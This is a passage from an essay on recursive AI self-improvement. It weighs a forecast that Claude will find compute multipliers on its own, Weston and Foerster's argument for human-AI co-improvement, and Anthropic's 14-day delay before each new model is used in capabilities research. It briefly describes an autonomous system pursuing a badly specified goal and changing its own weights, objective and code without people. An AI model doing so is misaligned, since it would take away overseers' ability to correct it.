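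The programmer Willison (2026) quoted a forecast on his blog that Claude will discover, without help, "compute multipliers", methods that get more out of the same computing power, and that the number of these methods will grow faster and faster as a result. This acceleration requires a further assumption. An AI that finds one such method a month by itself will keep finding one a month unless it gets better at the search, it gets more computing power or the search becomes easier.

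### The case for keeping people in the loop

Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, argue that AI companies should aim for people and AI to do research together, each making the other better at it, rather than aim for autonomy. The improver is then a team whose human members are also supposed to improve.

They expect this approach to be faster, because people and AI are currently good at different things, and safer, because people can correct the direction at each step, whereas an autonomous system might pursue a badly specified goal. They accept that AI already helps researchers write code and papers, but say this is mostly a by-product of making models more capable in general. They want developers to measure and train the skills of a good research partner directly, such as helping to choose problems and plan experiments.

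The claim about safety is easier to accept than the one about speed. Weston and Foerster present no experiment comparing a mixed team with an autonomous one, and Anthropic's code review bottleneck suggests that people can slow a project down. But Anthropic's test of research decisions offers some evidence that people and AI have different strengths. The models did well on decisions that researchers had gotten wrong and badly on those they had gotten right. Some of this difference comes from how Anthropic selected the cases, but a team that could tell the two kinds of cases apart would make better decisions than either the researchers or the models alone.

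Weston and Foerster think their plan, if it works, will eventually produce a superintelligent system that can improve itself without people. They call recursive self-improvement by AI alone a "currently theoretical vision" that would let a system change its weights, training data, objective, architecture and code. A team of people and AI could become a better improver long before AI can do this alone.

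Companies can also delay using a new model in the research that produces the next one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would, as an experiment, wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Here the system is the laboratory, and the wait delays when each new model becomes part of its improver.

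In Burtsev's model of recursive criticality, with an R of 1.5 and a six-month delay, a laboratory's lead takes at least 10.3 months to double. Adding 14 days to the delay would raise that minimum to about 11 months and give people two more weeks to examine a model before it helps to build the next one.
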